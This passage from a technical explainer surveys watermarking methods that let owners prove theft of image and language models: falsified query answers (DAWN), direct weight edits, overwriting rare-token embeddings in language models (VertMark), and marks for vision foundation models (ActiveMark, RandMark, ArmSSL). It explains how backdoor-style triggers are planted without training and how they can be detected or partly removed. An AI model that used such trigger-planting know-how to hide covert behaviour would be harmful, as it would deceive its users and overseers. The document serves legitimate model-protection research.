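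An add-on is therefore most useful when the thief can copy the product but not take it apart, such as when the product runs as one sealed component on a device. Wang and colleagues didn't test such packaging. An add-on probably also fails against a thief who trains a new model on the service's answers. Ordinary photographs rarely activate the add-on, so the new model would have little chance to learn its behavior.

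### False answers at the moment of the query

Szyller and colleagues designed DAWN for thieves who train a new model on a service's answers. It works in front of the service and gives false answers to fewer than 0.5% of each customer's queries, so an honest customer gets an occasional wrong label. A thief who trains a model on the false answers embeds the watermark without knowing it.

The service must decide which answers to falsify in a way that customers can't predict, and it must answer the same image the same way every time, or a thief could expose the false answers by asking twice. DAWN computes a keyed hash of each image, a number that looks random to anyone without the secret key $K_w$. The first 128 bits of the hash decide whether to falsify the answer:

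$$W(x) = 1 \text{ if } \text{HMAC}(K_w, x)[0,127] < r_w \times 2^{128}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The service falsifies a share $r_w$ of its answers. With $r_w = 0.005$, it falsifies an answer when the hash falls in the lowest 0.5% of its range. The other 128 bits of the hash determine how the service shuffles the highest probabilities among their classes. The false answer therefore has the same probabilities as the true one, but assigned differently among the classes.

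The share $r_w$ involves a trade-off, because DAWN can't tell thieves from honest customers and so gives false answers to both. A 90% accurate model that falsifies 0.5% of its answers loses about 0.45 percentage points of accuracy. Szyller and colleagues measured losses of 0.03 to 0.5 points, and they could demonstrate ownership of copies made by two known extraction methods with a probability of error below $2^{-64}$. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) notes that in Szyller and colleagues' experiments, the copies that did well on ordinary test images were also good at reproducing the false answers that mark them.

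The owner gets more evidence when the thief needs more queries. Lukas and colleagues found that copying an ImageNet model through its answers took at least 500,000 images, which would give the owner about 2,500 triggers if the owner falsified 0.5% of the answers. Copying a CIFAR-10 model took about 5,000 images, which would give only 25 triggers. By the binomial formula for ten classes, the copy would have to match 23 of those 25 for the probability of a chance match to fall below $2^{-64}$. The owner could accept a less extreme threshold, or falsify more answers and annoy more customers.

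The trigger set also identifies which customer stole the model, because each customer sends different images and the stolen copy reproduces the false answers to that customer's queries. A fixed trigger set can do this only if the owner makes a separate copy of the model for every customer.

DAWN does not need the secret answers to be in the protected model, but it relies fully on gradient training, which the thief does and the owner cannot control. Szyller and colleagues also assume that the thief has no independent way to check the answers. A thief who could label the images correctly would notice the errors, but would have less reason to steal the labels.

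The protection only covers theft through queries. If an employee copies the weights file, the copy doesn't include the false answers, which stay on the server. *DynaMarks* (2022) points out that the protection also fails when the model runs on a remote device, because the owner never sees the thief's queries and so doesn't know which images to use as triggers.

### Direct changes to a few weights

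Another group of methods keeps the secret answers in the protected model's weights but changes only a few weights. Wang and colleagues mention one such scheme, *Identification for Deep Neural Network* (Lao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which its subtitle describes as "simply adjusting few weights". Three of the same researchers, Yang, Lao and Li, had already published a related method in *Robust Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Bi-level Optimization* (2021). They developed it from fault attacks, which make a network misbehave by corrupting a few of its stored numbers. The method modifies "a tiny subset of weights", which they argue gives the owner better control over the model's behaviour than training all of them. Jiang and colleagues add that the method picks images near the decision boundary as triggers and doesn't retrain the whole network.

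A simplified edit to the output layer shows why images near the boundary are suitable. Suppose the layers before it turn a trigger into a list of numbers $h$, and the score of class $i$ is the product $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is that class's list of weights. The model answers "bird", and its score for the secret class "ship" is lower by a gap $g$. The smallest change to the "ship" weights that closes the gap is

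$$\Delta w_{\text{ship}} = g\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

This takes one multiplication and no training. The same change raises the "ship" score of any other image, with features $h'$, by

$$g\,\frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

If the gap is 0.5 and a photograph has an overlap of 0.2 with the trigger, its "ship" score rises by 0.1, which changes the prediction only if the photograph was already very close to the boundary. For a trigger that the model classifies very confidently, the gap might be 10. The same photograph's "ship" score would then rise by 2, and the model would misclassify many ordinary pictures as ships.

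Direct edits to a model's weights can plant a secret answer without gradient training. The edited model still needs careful checks on ordinary images, and the side effects add up with each additional trigger. If the edits are only in the output layer, they disappear when a buyer replaces that layer.

### Overwriting the words of a language model

The clearest case of a watermark without any training comes from language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and begins by looking up a list of numbers for each one. Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *VertMark*, overwrite the entries of eight rare tokens. They work with models for medicine, finance and law, and pair each rare token $t$ with a common word $r$ from the field:

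$$E_{\text{marked}}[t] = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,E_{\text{original}}[r] + \text{noise}$$

$E$ is the lookup table, and $\lambda$ is 1.5. The noise and the scaling make the pair harder to find by comparing entries. If the owner of a medical model pairs an obscure abbreviation with "tumour", the model will treat the abbreviation as "tumour" wherever it appears. The triggers come from a hash of the owner's identity and a secret key, so the owner can show that the triggers weren't chosen to suit the model's existing behaviour.

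To verify the mark, the owner sends a suspect service pairs of sentences that differ only in one word, the common one or its rare partner. A copy should treat both alike. Some models give the same answer whatever word is in the sentence, so for classification tasks Cheng and colleagues also try a control word. It resembles the trigger in meaning or form, such as "BBC" for the trigger "CBC", but isn't part of the watermark. They calculate the score as

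$$\text{score} = \frac{b - a}{b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of sentences whose answer changes when the trigger replaces the common word, and $b$ is the number for which the trigger and the control word lead to different answers. With $a = 4$ and $b = 40$, the score is 90%.

Embedding the watermark takes about 11 seconds, whatever the size of the model. A rival method that inserts and trains extra layers took between 2.4 and 48 hours. Across 13 tasks, performance fell by at most 0.56 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the models for those tasks, verification scores were between 80% and 94%. Cheng and colleagues say the watermark remains detectable because later fine-tuning mostly changes the deeper layers of a language model and hardly alters the lookup table.

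A single sentence is weak evidence of the mark, because on some tasks unmarked models behaved like marked ones on up to 22% of the test sentences. An owner therefore needs many sentences and a threshold well above 22%. The mark also isn't permanent. One removal attempt cut the score in the legal field from 87% to 50%, while the model did its job almost as well as before.

An image classifier takes continuous pixel values as input, so it has no equivalent of the lookup table and no rarely used entry that an owner could overwrite without affecting other pictures. The result shows that planting a backdoor doesn't inherently require training, but owners can't apply this edit to the classifiers that Wang and colleagues had in mind.

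### Models whose buyers replace the output layer

Owners now distribute many image models without a list of classes. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often without labels. It outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image. Buyers add their own output layer and train it for a task such as sorting products or outlining food on a plate.

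A pretrained encoder that outputs only embeddings has no class labels, so its owner can't teach it to call an abstract painting an "automobile". The buyer's classifier may cover only nine kinds of merchandise. The owner therefore has to mark the embedding in a way that survives the buyer's training. These models are also too expensive to train again, so most work on marking them still relies on some form of fine-tuning.

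Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, fine-tune only the later part of the network. They use 1,000 ImageNet images and assign each one a random message of 32 bits. Halfway through the network, a small encoder replaces one channel of the image's internal representation with a version that contains the message. The remaining layers process the altered representation, and a small decoder reads the message from the embedding at the end. They train the encoder, the decoder and the later layers together to minimise

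$$L = \lVert q(x) - \tilde{q}(x) \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert m - m' \rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the marked model's representation $\tilde{q}(x)$ close to the original $q(x)$. The second counts the differences between the message $m$ and the decoded message $m'$.

The block at which the encoder acts strongly affects whether the decoder can recover the message. In large transformers, a few internal values become extremely large from a certain block of layers onwards. Using 100 images, Chistyakova and Pautov found that this starts at block 12 of CLIP and block 18 of DINOv2, two widely used foundation models. In CLIP, when the first 12 blocks were frozen, the decoder recovered 93.8% of the messages without error. When fewer blocks were frozen, which left more of the network to train, it recovered none without error. With only the first block frozen, it got about 16 of the 32 bits wrong, as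 it would by guessing.

Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tune about half of CLIP's 24 blocks, though they call this part small. Embedding the watermark still took only 34.6 minutes on one graphics processor, while two fingerprinting methods needed 28 and 31 hours.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, later dropped the frozen layers. They fine-tune the entire model together with the encoder and decoder, and add random noise to each image so that the decoder learns to read the message from many slightly different versions. The owner then averages the errors over these versions. The table shows the share of the 1,000 messages that each method detected in modified copies of DINOv2, along with the results of ADV-TRA, the better of the two fingerprinting methods:

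| Change to the copy | ActiveMark (%) | RandMark (%) | ADV-TRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to classify images | 84.2 to 100 | 87.0 | 2.1 to 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned to outline objects | 99.0 | 75.0 | 0 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% of weights pruned | 49.5 | 100 | 8.6 |
| Independent models | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |

Fine-tuning the whole model made the mark much more resistant to heavy pruning, but the mark survived the buyer's fine-tuning on object outlines less well than ActiveMark's did. The fingerprints need no fine-tuning, but the buyer's training erased most of them.

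Whether these rates are good enough depends on the decision rule. Chistyakova and Pautov accept a message with up to five wrong bits, which random guessing would achieve about once in 18,000 tries. In both papers, they calculate that a copy should show at least 750 of the 1,000 messages, and an independent model no more than 600. By that rule, ActiveMark would miss the copy with 40% of its weights pruned, and RandMark's result after training on object outlines is exactly at the threshold for a copy.

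After five epochs of training CLIP to outline food, the decoder recovered 97% of RandMark's messages and none of those embedded with the noisy training of Bansal and colleagues. The RandMark model also did the task better, scoring 0.55 against 0.46.

Neither method works through a service that returns only labels, such as "shoes" or "kitchenware". To check for ActiveMark, the owner has to insert the encoder's output into an internal layer, which requires the copy's weights. To check for RandMark, the owner has to read the copy's embeddings. The owner could run either check if a buyer licensed the model and resold it as a file, but neither if the buyer offered it only through a website that returned labels, unless a court ordered access.

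### A mark that shows through the buyer's classifier

Jiang and colleagues designed ArmSSL for the hidden case. They train the model to react strongly to a pattern that would barely affect an unmarked model, so that the reaction shows in the output of whatever classifier the buyer builds on top. The method doesn't need any particular label to appear.

The owner picks a group of similar images and makes a second version of each with the pattern added. Fine-tuning then makes the embeddings of the two versions as unrelated as possible, by pushing the cosine similarity between them towards zero:

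$$L_{wm} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \left|\cos\left(e(x_i),\, e(x_i^{w})\right)\right|$$

Here $S$ is the number of pairs, $e$ is the model, and $x_i^w$ is the image with the pattern. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are orthogonal. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images the same as in the unmarked model.

Two more terms make the mark harder to detect. In earlier schemes, the embeddings of the triggers formed a tight cluster far from those of ordinary images, and two existing detectors found these marks in 99% to 100% of cases. Jiang and colleagues spread the trigger embeddings among those of ordinary images from other groups. The same detectors were then 50% to 55% accurate, little better than chance.

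To check a suspect service, the owner sends each image with and without the pattern and compares the model's confidence in its answers. An unmarked model's confidence might be 0.90 for a truck and 0.88 for the same truck with the pattern. A copy's confidence might drop from 0.90 to 0.35. The owner then tests whether the average drop is larger than a set margin, 0.15 for models trained on small datasets and 0.20 for those trained on ImageNet. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the owner claims that the model is a copy.

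Copies of the marked models gave p-values of about $10^{-16}$ or lower on a range of new tasks. For DINOv2, the p-value was $3 \times 10^{-25}$, and it was still $10^{-17}$ after the buyer fine-tuned every layer. Twenty pairs were enough to bring the p-values below 0.05, but one was 0.018, which would be weak evidence for an accusation. With 200 pairs, every p-value was below $10^{-16}$, and the test took about ten seconds.

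These tiny p-values make the case for theft look much stronger than it is. They measure how sure the owner can be that the pattern lowers the model's confidence by more than the margin, not how often an innocent model would do the same. Jiang and colleagues tested 64 independently trained models for this and flagged none, which is consistent with an actual false-claim rate as high as 4.6%.

Fine-tuning to embed the watermark took 4% to 8% of the original training time, close to what Lukas and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers. Models trained on CIFAR-10 lost between 0.25 and 0.61 points of accuracy on later tasks, and those trained on ImageNet lost 1.13 points. Jiang and colleagues think models learn finer distinctions from the larger dataset, which small changes to the weights disturb more easily. Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet makes embedding harder, although they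 reported a far larger loss. For a model that cost $500,000 to train, 8% of the training time would come to about $40,000, a noticeable expense that an owner might accept to protect the model.

Verification through the buyer's classifier requires confidence scores, so it doesn't work if the service returns only the top label. Jiang and colleagues discuss an earlier scheme that compares top labels instead, but they argue that it can fail when the buyer's images differ a lot from those the model was trained on.
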